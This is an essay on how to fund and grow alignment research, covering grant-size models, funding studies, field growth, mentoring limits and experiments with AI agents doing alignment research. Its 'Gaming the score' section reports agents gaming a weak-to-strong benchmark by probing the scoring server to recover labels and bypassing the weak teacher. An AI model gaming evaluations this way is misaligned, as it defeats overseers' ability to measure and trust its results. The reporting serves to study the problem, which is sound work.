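A funder has to decide how much money each researcher gets, even if it cannot reliably tell who is exceptional. If some researchers are much more able than others, the same grant may achieve more in their hands. But there are also two reasons to spread the money. The first $100,000 usually helps a researcher more than the tenth $100,000, and the funder may have picked the wrong person.

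### Dividing a budget between two researchers

Suppose a researcher's output equals ability × √money, so a grant has to be four times as large to produce twice as much. Clara has an ability of 2, Ben has an ability of 1, and a funder has $1 million to split between them. If Clara gets x million dollars, their total output is 2√x + √(1 − x).

At the best split, an extra dollar adds the same output whether Clara or Ben receives it. That added output is proportional to ability divided by √money, so if x is Clara's share, 2/√x must equal 1/√(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8. Clara gets $800,000 and Ben gets $200,000. With any number of researchers, the best grants are proportional to ability squared.

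| Split | Total output |
|---|---|
| Everything to Clara | 2.00 |
| 80% to Clara, 20% to Ben | 2.24 |
| Half each | 2.12 |
| 20% to Clara, 80% to Ben | 1.79 |

Although Clara is twice as able, an equal split produces more than giving her all the money. The best split produces only 5% more than an equal one, while giving 80% to the less able person produces 20% less than the best split.

Now suppose the funder is unsure which of them is more able and puts the probability that it is Clara at p. Clara's expected ability is then 1 + p and Ben's is 2 − p, and the best grants are proportional to the squares of these numbers.

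| Funder's confidence that Clara is abler | Clara's best share | Expected gain over an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 75% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 69% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 63% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

A funder who is 70% sure but gives Clara 80% of the money should expect less output than from an equal split. Giving her 80% is better than splitting equally only if the funder is at least 74% sure.

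The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each researcher's output is ability × money^b, with b below 1, total output is highest when grants are proportional to ability^(1/(1−b)). If two researchers share the money and one is twice as able, that one should get 72% of it if b is 0.25 and 94% if b is 0.75. If b is 1 or more, the abler researcher should get all of it. The formula assumes that even a tiny grant is useful, which is often false. If every worthwhile project costs at least $600,000, a funder with $1 million can support only one person.

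Suppose a funder applies the square-root rule to a whole field in which Q (the personal multiplier on a paper's citations) varies as much as it does in theoretical computer science. If the funder knew everyone's Q, it should give the top 1% of researchers about 15% of the money. If its estimates captured only half of the variance in the logarithm of Q, it should give the 1% with the highest estimates about 8%. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* reports that the top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of project grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). That is within the range the rule gives, although some of the concentration is due to expensive experiments.

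### What studies of grant size have found

At the best split, Clara gets four times as much money as Ben and produces four times as much. In this model, the best split gives everyone the same output per dollar. If people with large grants produce less per dollar than people with small ones, their grants are probably too large.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, made this comparison for 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They related each researcher's four-year funding from Canada's main science council to their publications and citations. A slope of 1 would mean that researchers with 10% larger grants typically had 10% more output, and a slope below 1 would mean that those with larger grants typically had less output per dollar.

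For total citations, the slopes were 0.73, 0.76 and 1.14 in the three fields, and none was clearly different from 1. For the number of highly cited papers, the slopes were between 0.22 and 0.43, all well below 1. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure. The council's division of money looks reasonable if the goal is total citations, but too concentrated if the goal is highly cited papers, which are closer to what alignment funders want.

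Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on a large grant with two randomly chosen researchers who each had half as much. The well-funded researcher's best paper had an expected 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with half the money. But it had 14% fewer than the pair's best paper, and the pair's total number of highly cited papers was 20% higher. Funding two people gives the funder two chances at an unusually good result, and results varied so much between people that the second chance was worth more than giving one person the extra money.

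However, Fortin and Currie counted all of a researcher's papers, including those funded by other money. Someone who would have written ten papers anyway and receives a $10,000 grant appears to produce a paper for every $1,000, even if the grant changed nothing. This makes small grants look better than they are. Comparing the same researchers over time partly avoids the problem, and when Fortin and Currie did this, they found that researchers whose grants grew did not publish more as a result. However, four years may be too short for a larger grant to show its effect.

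The same flaw is more serious in the largest study. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, examined 182,810 Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine that started between 1991 and 2013. They measured novelty by counting "emerging keywords", the fastest-growing 5% of subject terms in the medical literature at the time. Researchers with larger grants generally used more of these keywords. But projects that received less than 5 million yen in total (roughly $45,000) produced the most per yen, both of emerging keywords overall and of the few that later became very common.

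Ohniwa and colleagues divided all the keywords in a researcher's papers over the next six years by the size of the grant, instead of counting only the increase. A small grant to an already active researcher will therefore almost always score well. They also counted only the lead researcher's papers, which leaves out much of what a large team produces. Their data show that people with small grants did a lot of work per yen, but not that the grants caused the work.

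Most other studies had similar findings. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. Seventeen found that larger grants brought diminishing returns, no further improvement or worse results. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but did not check whether the benefit levelled off.

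The funding level at which returns diminished varied widely between studies. Among 2,938 grants from one NIH institute, funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 brought only modest gains, and laboratories with more than about $750,000 published less. At another NIH institute, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million. One reason may be that some studies looked at a laboratory's funding and others at the total for a project.

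The 2009 economic stimulus let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute pay for 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. These grants were typically little more than half as large as the 458 that had made the cutoff, but they earned about as many citations per dollar. A funder would thus have gained little by moving money from one group to the other.

A South African scheme gave 76 researchers prestigious chairs and a great deal of money. The holders published somewhat more than comparable researchers without chairs, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much.

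Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that most countries have probably concentrated funding too much. They warn that the evidence comes mostly from North America and from medical research. Ten of the 24 studies with data on funding and performance only correlated the two, without adjusting for other differences between researchers. The main arguments they report for large grants are that some work needs expensive equipment or a minimum number of people, and that secure money lets a group take risks. But the leader of a very large group may spend nearly all their time on management and applications. Several studies found that groups of about five to eight people were the most productive.

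### Paying for people instead of projects

Some funders concentrate money on selected people and also give them much more freedom. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supported scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

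Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won major early-career awards. They gave more weight to those in the second group whose earlier records most resembled the HHMI scientists' records. After appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also published more papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before, as one would expect from people who take more risks.

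This is the best evidence for concentration, but HHMI did not choose at random. Its reviewers may have noticed promise that the scientists' records did not show, so some of the difference may come from selection rather than funding. The scientists also got more money, more time and more freedom at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A funder might get much of the benefit from longer grants of ordinary size.

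Long and generous grants do not always lead to more risk-taking. Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) quotes research on the ERC, the European Union's main funder of basic science. Established scientists who won its grants did not take significantly more risks afterwards. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants rejected at the second stage. Although the programme was meant to give exceptional people freedom, it was less likely to choose applicants who had done risky work before, even if they had written papers in the top 1% of their field.

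### Applicants just above and below the line

To avoid selection bias, economists compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one. The two groups should be nearly alike, so later differences are probably due to the grant.

In the Netherlands, early-career researchers who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped competing for grants, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Thijs Bol, who led the Dutch study, says in *Inequality in science funding* (2018) that the narrow winners were also 50% more likely to be professors by 2018. Because of this cumulative advantage, a funder's first decision about someone can concentrate money for years, even if that decision was nearly random.

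The effects on research itself are much smaller. IZA, a labour economics institute, describes a study of researchers who applied for ERC grants between 2007 and 2013. Winning a grant did not significantly increase productivity overall, though it did among early-career physicists. It also made winners more likely to get other EU grants. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar result in the United Kingdom. Grants there increased later research income but had no effect on other academic outcomes overall, though women who won grants gained more in citations and influence than women who did not.

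In the United States, applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant even went on to do work with more impact than those who narrowly won one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* follows both groups for ten years. The narrow losers had on average $0.29 million less NIH money in the first five years. Some of them left research, and if these were the weaker ones, the average of the rest would rise. According to the study, this explains only part of the difference in impact.

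These comparisons show the effect of a grant better than correlations do, but only for applicants near the cutoff. A funder cannot use them to predict what would happen if the ten best applicants got twice as much. Many rejected applicants also found money elsewhere, so the studies mostly compare more funding with less, rather than some funding with none.

Because reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, some funders have tried partial lotteries. In the Volkswagen Foundation's pilot, reviewers rejected weak proposals, funded the few they all considered outstanding, and drew lots among the rest. But if output grows with the square root of funding, splitting $1 million equally between two equally promising people produces 41% more than giving it all to one of them chosen at random. A lottery therefore makes most sense when half a grant would be too little to do the work.

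Splitting a budget into many small grants also takes researchers' time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If one proposal in five succeeds, applicants spend 580 hours for every grant awarded. That may be acceptable for a $1 million grant, but it could use up much of the benefit of a $30,000 one, so small grants need short applications.

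### Where alignment's money comes from

The largest philanthropic funder of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. It has 12 times as many mentions in the acknowledgments of conference papers on safety as the next philanthropic funder.

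The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it for work on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and often supports individuals.

Governments have also become a substantial source of funding. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon contributed computing power. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project had chosen its first 60 recipients in eight countries.

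AI companies pay for outside research too. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI, with individual awards of $100,000 to $2 million. Anthropic runs a fellowship that offered $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing power, to fellows starting in 2026. But companies probably spend far more on their own staff. If each costs $500,000 a year, the 40 safety researchers McAleese attributed to Anthropic would cost $20 million a year, excluding computing power. That is about as much as the Alignment Project's original budget.

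The right grant size depends on the kind of alignment research. Computing power accounts for almost half the cost of an Anthropic fellow, and an experimenter can use still more money to train larger models or run more tests, so returns may diminish slowly. A conceptual researcher mainly needs a salary, and once that is secure, another $500,000 may do little except pay for assistants. Even a funder who believes conceptual progress depends on very few people therefore has little reason to give each of them a very large grant. The funder would do more good by guaranteeing their salaries for five or ten years and spending the rest on other people with unusual ideas.

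Grants to individuals let a funder try many unproven researchers, because a year's salary costs much less than a new organisation and the funder can stop if nothing comes of the work. But people on short individual grants often have no mentor, colleagues or job security, and have to start applying for more funding soon after they begin. Organisations can provide these things and share the cost of computing power and administration, though their leaders decide what most of the staff work on.

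A funder can combine the two approaches by starting with small grants and giving more to those who do well. In the two-researcher example, the funder would divide the money equally in the first year and move toward 80% for Clara as her work showed her ability. But Connectors, the people who originate research directions, are hard to judge from early results. A lenient first review, like the one HHMI used, is one way to avoid dropping them too soon.

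### Few recipients and few funders

The number of funders does not determine how many researchers receive money. A single foundation could pay 600 people equal salaries, and ten foundations could all support the same five people. Aagaard and colleagues point out that funders can end up supporting the same people by accident when they use similar criteria and do not know what the others have already paid for.

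A dominant funder can employ specialists, see which problems nobody is working on, and promise money for long enough that people will leave secure jobs. Researchers also spend less time on applications. But its mistakes affect the whole field. If it supplies 60% of the grant money and halves its budget, the field loses 30% of that money at once. Researchers may also avoid criticising its views or choosing topics it is known to dislike. In medicine, after a star researcher died, outsiders entered the subfield less readily where the star's collaborators held more of the NIH funding, which suggests that control of money can discourage new approaches.

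More funders help only if they judge independently. Suppose ten funders each have a 30% chance of supporting a strange but correct idea. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one will support it is 97%. If they all ask the same advisers, the chance could be as low as 30%. This matters in alignment because few people have enough experience to advise a funder. The Alignment Project adds a public body that makes its own selections, but some of its money comes from AI companies, which have an interest in what alignment researchers conclude.

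Some alignment researchers oppose large amounts of government funding. They argue that politicians cannot judge the work and will defer to whoever looks like an expert. If the money attracts many people who work on easy but irrelevant problems, they will soon set the field's standards, advise the funders and train the next recruits. In cancer research, clinical trials eventually show which ideas work, but alignment has no equivalent test for very capable AI.

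Others reply that private funders also decide mostly on superficial signs of quality, and that governments have long supported specialised research that politicians do not understand. France, for example, pays for many permanent posts in mathematics, and French mathematicians have won nearly as many Fields Medals as Americans. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, so the example supports public funding more strongly for the mathematical parts of alignment than for the rest. The case for public money is also stronger for experimental work, where results provide some check on quality, than for conceptual work. Several independent funders with their own technical staff would probably be a safer source of money for conceptual work than one large foundation or government programme.

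## Whether to add more researchers

A funder can spend a larger alignment budget on people already in the field or on bringing in new ones. Whether new people would help depends on what they work on, how much of the best researchers' time they take up, and whether anyone would notice a good idea from one of them.

### The case for a larger field

By one rough estimate, about 100,000 people did machine-learning research when only 300 worked on alignment. The gap is probably widening. If AI research as a whole grows by 35% a year and technical safety by 21%, the ratio doubles about every six years. Progress in the larger field determines how long alignment researchers have to do their work, but alignment can also recruit from that field's very large pool of people.

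Woods and Ace argue that hard problems have usually taken many people. Except in the early days of science, they write, there have been thousands or tens of thousands of scientists for each one who made a significant breakthrough. By their count, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, so the lack of progress did not surprise them. Someone else made the same point, arguing that cancer research would have produced far fewer results with only 300 people, however well they worked together. But cancer researchers can test their ideas in clinical trials, while alignment researchers have no such test for superintelligent AI.

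Woods also thinks that researchers have tried surprisingly few approaches and that a larger field would try more. That would make it more likely that at least one works, but only if some of the newcomers worked on new approaches. If they all joined existing approaches and those were doomed, the extra people would make no difference.

### Whether newcomers would try anything new

One commenter on Woods and Ace's essay expected most newcomers to join existing projects rather than spread out, because they want structure, guidance and a community. The commenter thought ten thousand people working from today's confused ideas would pursue whatever was easy to measure. Many of the researchers with the best chance of a real advance were already busy dealing with newcomers, the commenter wrote, and several had complained that their surroundings had become worse for thinking.

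Woods replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organisations, where each person would deal with no more colleagues than now. Cities and groups of start-ups seem to produce more new ideas as they grow. The commenter answered that start-ups have a simple measure of success, money, while many people who enter alignment are confused about what the problem is.

The commenter also argued that large groups tend to conform. In 2020 more countries and researchers than ever before could experiment with responses to a pandemic, but most governments adopted the same policies and rejected the same alternatives. Another reader named Sweden as an exception. The commenter accepted that there was probably more scientific innovation than in earlier pandemics. This part of the comparison is the closest to alignment research, because no single employer can forbid an experiment throughout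 a research field the way a government can throughout a country.

Readers also disagreed about the field's recent record. One saw rapid growth in new research groups and agendas. The commenter agreed about the groups but thought nearly all the agendas were at least five years old. Researchers have since developed steering and inoculation prompting and discovered emergent misalignment, so the field's growth has not stopped new experimental work. The complaint still applies to new ways of stating the central problem, since both well-known conceptual results described earlier date from before 2020.

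### A hundredfold growth with little conceptual progress

A similar exchange followed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had only sped it up. One participant wrote that the number of people working on "alignment" had grown about a hundredfold, but that most of the resulting work avoided the real problem. The participant also doubted that the past ten years of agent foundations had covered even a tenth of the work needed. Even with a hundred years to build the field slowly and shape its culture, they would give it only about a 25% chance of success.

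The hundredfold figure is plausible if the field grew from the five people Woods and Ace count to the 600 McAleese counts. But a field can grow enormously without adding many conceptual researchers, and McAleese counts only 12 FTEs in agent foundations and theoretical alignment. If most of the original five did conceptual work, that part of the field has grown two- or threefold, not a hundredfold, so its slow progress doesn't show what a hundred times as many conceptual researchers would achieve.

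Another participant thought the decade had gone well for such a small field. Researchers had learned a good deal about the algorithms inside neural networks, and the paper on learned optimisers had explained a central part of the problem to many people who had missed it. The particle-physics laboratory CERN costs about €1.2 billion a year, which this participant guessed was more than the total spent on AI safety over 20 years. They would have felt good about the field's progress if it had a hundred years to go, but they worried about the lack of time.

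A third participant said that rapid progress on deep problems usually takes a few once-in-a-generation geniuses, a large group of researchers, or both. They wanted a dozen people of Scott Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities, or 144 people. Another participant thought the problem might need many hundreds of geniuses. So even the people in this discussion who most valued exceptional ability wanted far more researchers than conceptual alignment has.

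### Why people drift toward easier problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the independent researcher John Wentworth gave an explanation for this drift. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Part of his explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob enter the field through a training programme. Alice spends a few months studying how to make an AI report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check it. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and gets some small but tangible results. He stays, and funders keep paying him, whether or not his results matter for superintelligence.

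This kind of selection does not by itself make growth harmful. Suppose 100 people enter the field each year, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, half of the people working on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of those working on easy ones do. The field will settle at 600 people, with 100 on hard problems and 500 on easy ones. If 200 people enter each year instead, it will settle at 1,200, with 200 on hard problems. The share stays at one in six, but twice as many people work on what Wentworth thinks matters. Growth would do harm only if it drove people away from hard problems or made them less productive there.

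Wentworth also thinks that when individual newcomers glimpse the hard version of a problem and see no way to start, they turn to an easier version within seconds. In his view, progress takes roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, but the field has recruited mostly ordinary science and engineering students through university clubs. He opposes growth through these usual channels, but he would recruit people with a physicist's skills and let them form a community largely separate from the present one.

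One reviewer of the essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should work where they can make progress. The reviewer added that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that in many fields most work is poor but a few people still do good work. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and defended work on sparse autoencoders and debate.

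Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that AI companies have improved their models in smaller steps than some people feared, so researchers can correct their methods from one model to the next instead of having to succeed on the first try. This supports the first reviewer's view. If that continues, solving today's easier problems is a reasonable way to prepare for harder ones. Wentworth's criticism would matter much more if a later model were the first that could defeat its overseers, since earlier successes might not carry over. Some people oppose growth for the opposite reason to Wentworth's. They think alignment is already going well and that additional people would do more good elsewhere.

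### How large fields treat new ideas

Growth could also make good ideas harder to notice. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, measuring a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

In larger fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The most-cited 1% of electrical engineering papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

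Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new ones by how they relate to well-known work, so authors learn to present their ideas that way. New ideas also compete for attention, and when many arrive at once, none may get enough to spread through the field. In small fields, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, such papers took less than a year, which suggests that papers there could no longer reach the top by gaining recognition gradually.

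They also counted disruptive papers. A paper is disruptive if most later papers that cite it do not also cite the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. The last column multiplies their percentages by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Disruptive | In the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
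| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers in total, but a field with a hundred times as many papers produces only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. On these figures, growth has steeply diminishing returns but does not reduce the number of new ideas. Whether growth slows progress depends on whether readers can still find those ideas.

The evidence that size causes these patterns is weaker than the raw figures suggest. Fields get larger as they get older, and an older field may have settled on its famous papers because they are right. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each field with itself over time and adjusts for the calendar year. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much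 as 15 years of ageing. That is roughly a third of the rise of about 0.25 implied by the unadjusted figures.

Experienced scientists were affected too. When a field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers. Having experienced researchers therefore does little to protect a field from this effect. But Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, and citation habits are only an indirect sign of how fast a field progresses. Longer reference lists could also make papers look less disruptive, because later authors would more often cite both a paper and its sources.

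Alignment is still at the small end of this range. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, so the field could grow tenfold and still publish fewer than 10,000 papers a year there. But many safety researchers also have to follow machine learning as a whole, and those conferences alone accepted more than 12,000 papers that year.

A large field is probably more likely to overlook new conceptual work than new tools. A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), points out that new tools, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, can still spread quickly in a large field if one small laboratory can check that they work. Sparse autoencoders spread through alignment in much the same way. A new theory of what an aligned AI would be has no such test, so it needs patient readers, and a crowded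 field may have fewer of them.

### How many people the field can train

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

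Organisations have responded by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They most trust candidates they have worked with or who are recommended by a colleague whose judgment they know. Academic references help little because, one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Hiring people who need so little supervision protects senior researchers' time, but it also means few organisations train the next senior researchers.

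MATS Research presents these findings as impressions and gives no count of how many interviewees held each view. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and MATS has an interest in showing that training is scarce. Some larger organisations did have enough people to supervise new staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

A simple calculation shows how much a shortage of mentors could slow growth. Suppose the field has 200 senior researchers who each train two juniors at a time, and that after three years one junior in four becomes senior and the rest leave research. The number of seniors then grows by half every three years, reaching 300 after three years and 450 after six. At this rate, about 14.5% a year, the field doubles in about five years.

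| Training conditions | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Two juniors each, one in four becomes senior | 14.5% | 5.1 years |
| Same, but 5% of seniors leave each year | 10.7% | 6.8 years |
| Three juniors each, one in four becomes senior | 20.5% | 3.7 years |
| Three juniors each, one in six becomes senior | 14.5% | 5.1 years |
| Two juniors each, half become senior | 26% | 3 years |
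| Two juniors each, one in four becomes senior after two years | 22.5% | 3.4 years |

Taking on a third junior doesn't raise the expected number of successes if thinner supervision lowers the success rate from one in four to one in six. Doubling the success rate through better selection and teaching helps more than taking on 50% more juniors.

McAleese's estimate of 21% growth a year is higher than the rate in the first row. If the field kept growing at 21% while the number of seniors grew at 14.5%, after six years there would be more than three juniors for each senior instead of two. The field can avoid this if its training works better than in the example or if it hires people who are already senior elsewhere.

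### What the mentor gives up

Training also takes senior researchers' time away from their own work. If two juniors take up 30% of a mentor's time, three years of supervision use up 0.9 years of senior research. On average, the field gains half a new senior researcher, who needs another 1.8 years to make up for this loss, so the total recovers a little under five years after training starts, not counting what the juniors produce along the way. Training therefore reduces the total amount of research if the deadline is four years away, but with a ten-year deadline the field loses 0.9 years of work and gains 3.5.

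The field loses much more research if the mentor is exceptional. A mentor whose work is worth 4.6 times the median researcher's, like the top 1% in theoretical computer science, gives up the equivalent of about 4.1 years of a median researcher's work. If the new researchers are of median ability, the field needs more than 11 years to recover the loss. This supports the complaint that newcomers take up the time of the people most likely to make an advance, but the remedy is to let other senior people do most of the teaching. The exceptional researcher should still teach some students, since Waldinger found that better mathematics departments produced much more successful students.

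### What a training programme adds

The training programme MATS led more safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other organisation. But some of its fellows would have written safety papers at a university or company if MATS had not existed, so its contribution to the field is smaller than its output.

The same is true of jobs. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later, and 60 of them would have done so without it. The programme has then added 20 people to the field. If each place costs $50,000, the programme spends $62,500 for every fellow who gets a job there, but $250,000 for every person it adds.

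Even 20 may be too many. If organisations have a fixed number of places because mentors are scarce, each fellow they hire takes a place from someone else. The programme would then change who works in the field but not how many people do. It could still be valuable if it helped organisations choose better people or made fellows productive sooner.

A programme could measure its effect on fellows by following applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, as economists have done with research grants. If it followed 100 of each and found that 80 of the accepted applicants and 60 of the rejected ones had jobs in the field, the true effect would probably be between 8 and 32 percentage points. Many rejected applicants would join another programme, so the result would show the value of one more place, not of training in general. A job in the field does not guarantee useful research, so the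 programme could also ask senior researchers to judge both groups' work without knowing which applicants it had accepted.

Employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision, so some wanted longer trials. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates, though each candidate would finish less research.

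### Experienced people who cannot get in

The field could grow faster by hiring experienced professionals, but some of them are struggling to enter it. Interviews published in 2026 covered 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

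Employers were overwhelmed as well. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, and others with impressive records did poorly in work trials. But one employer regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Even so, some posts stayed empty for months. Several organisations admitted they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field, and some asked applicants about community events and vocabulary that outsiders had no reason to know.

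The professionals mostly came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they are probably more frustrated than typical applicants. Many had worked in policy, law, operations or communications. Their difficulties are therefore better evidence about hiring for those jobs than about a shortage of places for experienced researchers. A former government official can't take over work from an overworked interpretability mentor, though a good research manager might.

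Hiring experienced researchers from machine learning, mathematics or physics could make a large difference. In the example with 200 senior researchers, hiring 30 of them a year would bring the total after three years to 390 instead of 300, even before the new arrivals trained anyone. They would probably need some months to learn the field's problems, and some would turn out to lack research taste for them. But they would need much less supervision than new graduates, and those who did well could start training others years sooner.

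## Research done by AI agents

A funder who cannot find enough researchers or mentors can now pay for some research by AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. A laboratory can start a hundred copies in an afternoon, without a senior researcher first having to mentor each one for three years.

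Copying AI agents makes it easy to add more researchers, and also more ability in whatever the agents are good at. An exceptional person can work on only a few problems at a time, but copies of an agent that is exceptionally good at some kind of experiment can work on a thousand. However, a thousand copies of one model tend to produce much more similar ideas than a thousand people would, and copies that all try the same idea contribute no more than one copy would.

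Anthropic published two experiments with automated alignment researchers in 2026, one in April and one in August. The August paper is not an independent check on the April one, because the papers have two authors in common and Anthropic sells the model behind the agents. Both teams released their code, so outsiders can repeat the work.

### Nine agents on one problem

The April experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for an AI more capable than humans. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a very small model judge which of two chat answers was better, and it was often wrong. They wanted a model eight times as large, trained on those judgments, to do as well as if it had been trained on correct ones.

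The measure of success was the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model is right 65% of the time when trained on the teacher's labels, it scores 0.25.

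Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and could post findings to a forum, share code and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method scored 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

The agents put in much more time than the researchers. Two people who each work eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, roughly the same as all the agents' hours and computing power. The agents could also start from the researchers' versions of the older methods.

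Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the examples where the weak model was most confident and then on all of them. Agents also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. Beating 0.23 evidently did not require one rare insight, since many different ideas worked and the agents had time to try them.

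The agents scored higher when each was assigned a different direction. The team that reached 0.97 had deliberately vague directions, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine had no assigned directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the researchers' score, so its best result was a little under 0.69. With only one team of each kind, some of the difference could be luck.

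In smaller trials during development, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. They did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than when they could plan their own work, and much worse when Claude had written a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to one wasted time on it.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and saw whether it worked. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score.

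None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the test, but the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

To test whether the legitimate methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. They also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect that the way they asked the larger model for its preferences was too simple. But the agents had tuned their ideas to two small models and one dataset, so some of the gain may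 well be specific to those models and that dataset.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study covered more problems and compared the agents with more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), helping with disguised harmful requests, and saying something false under pressure.

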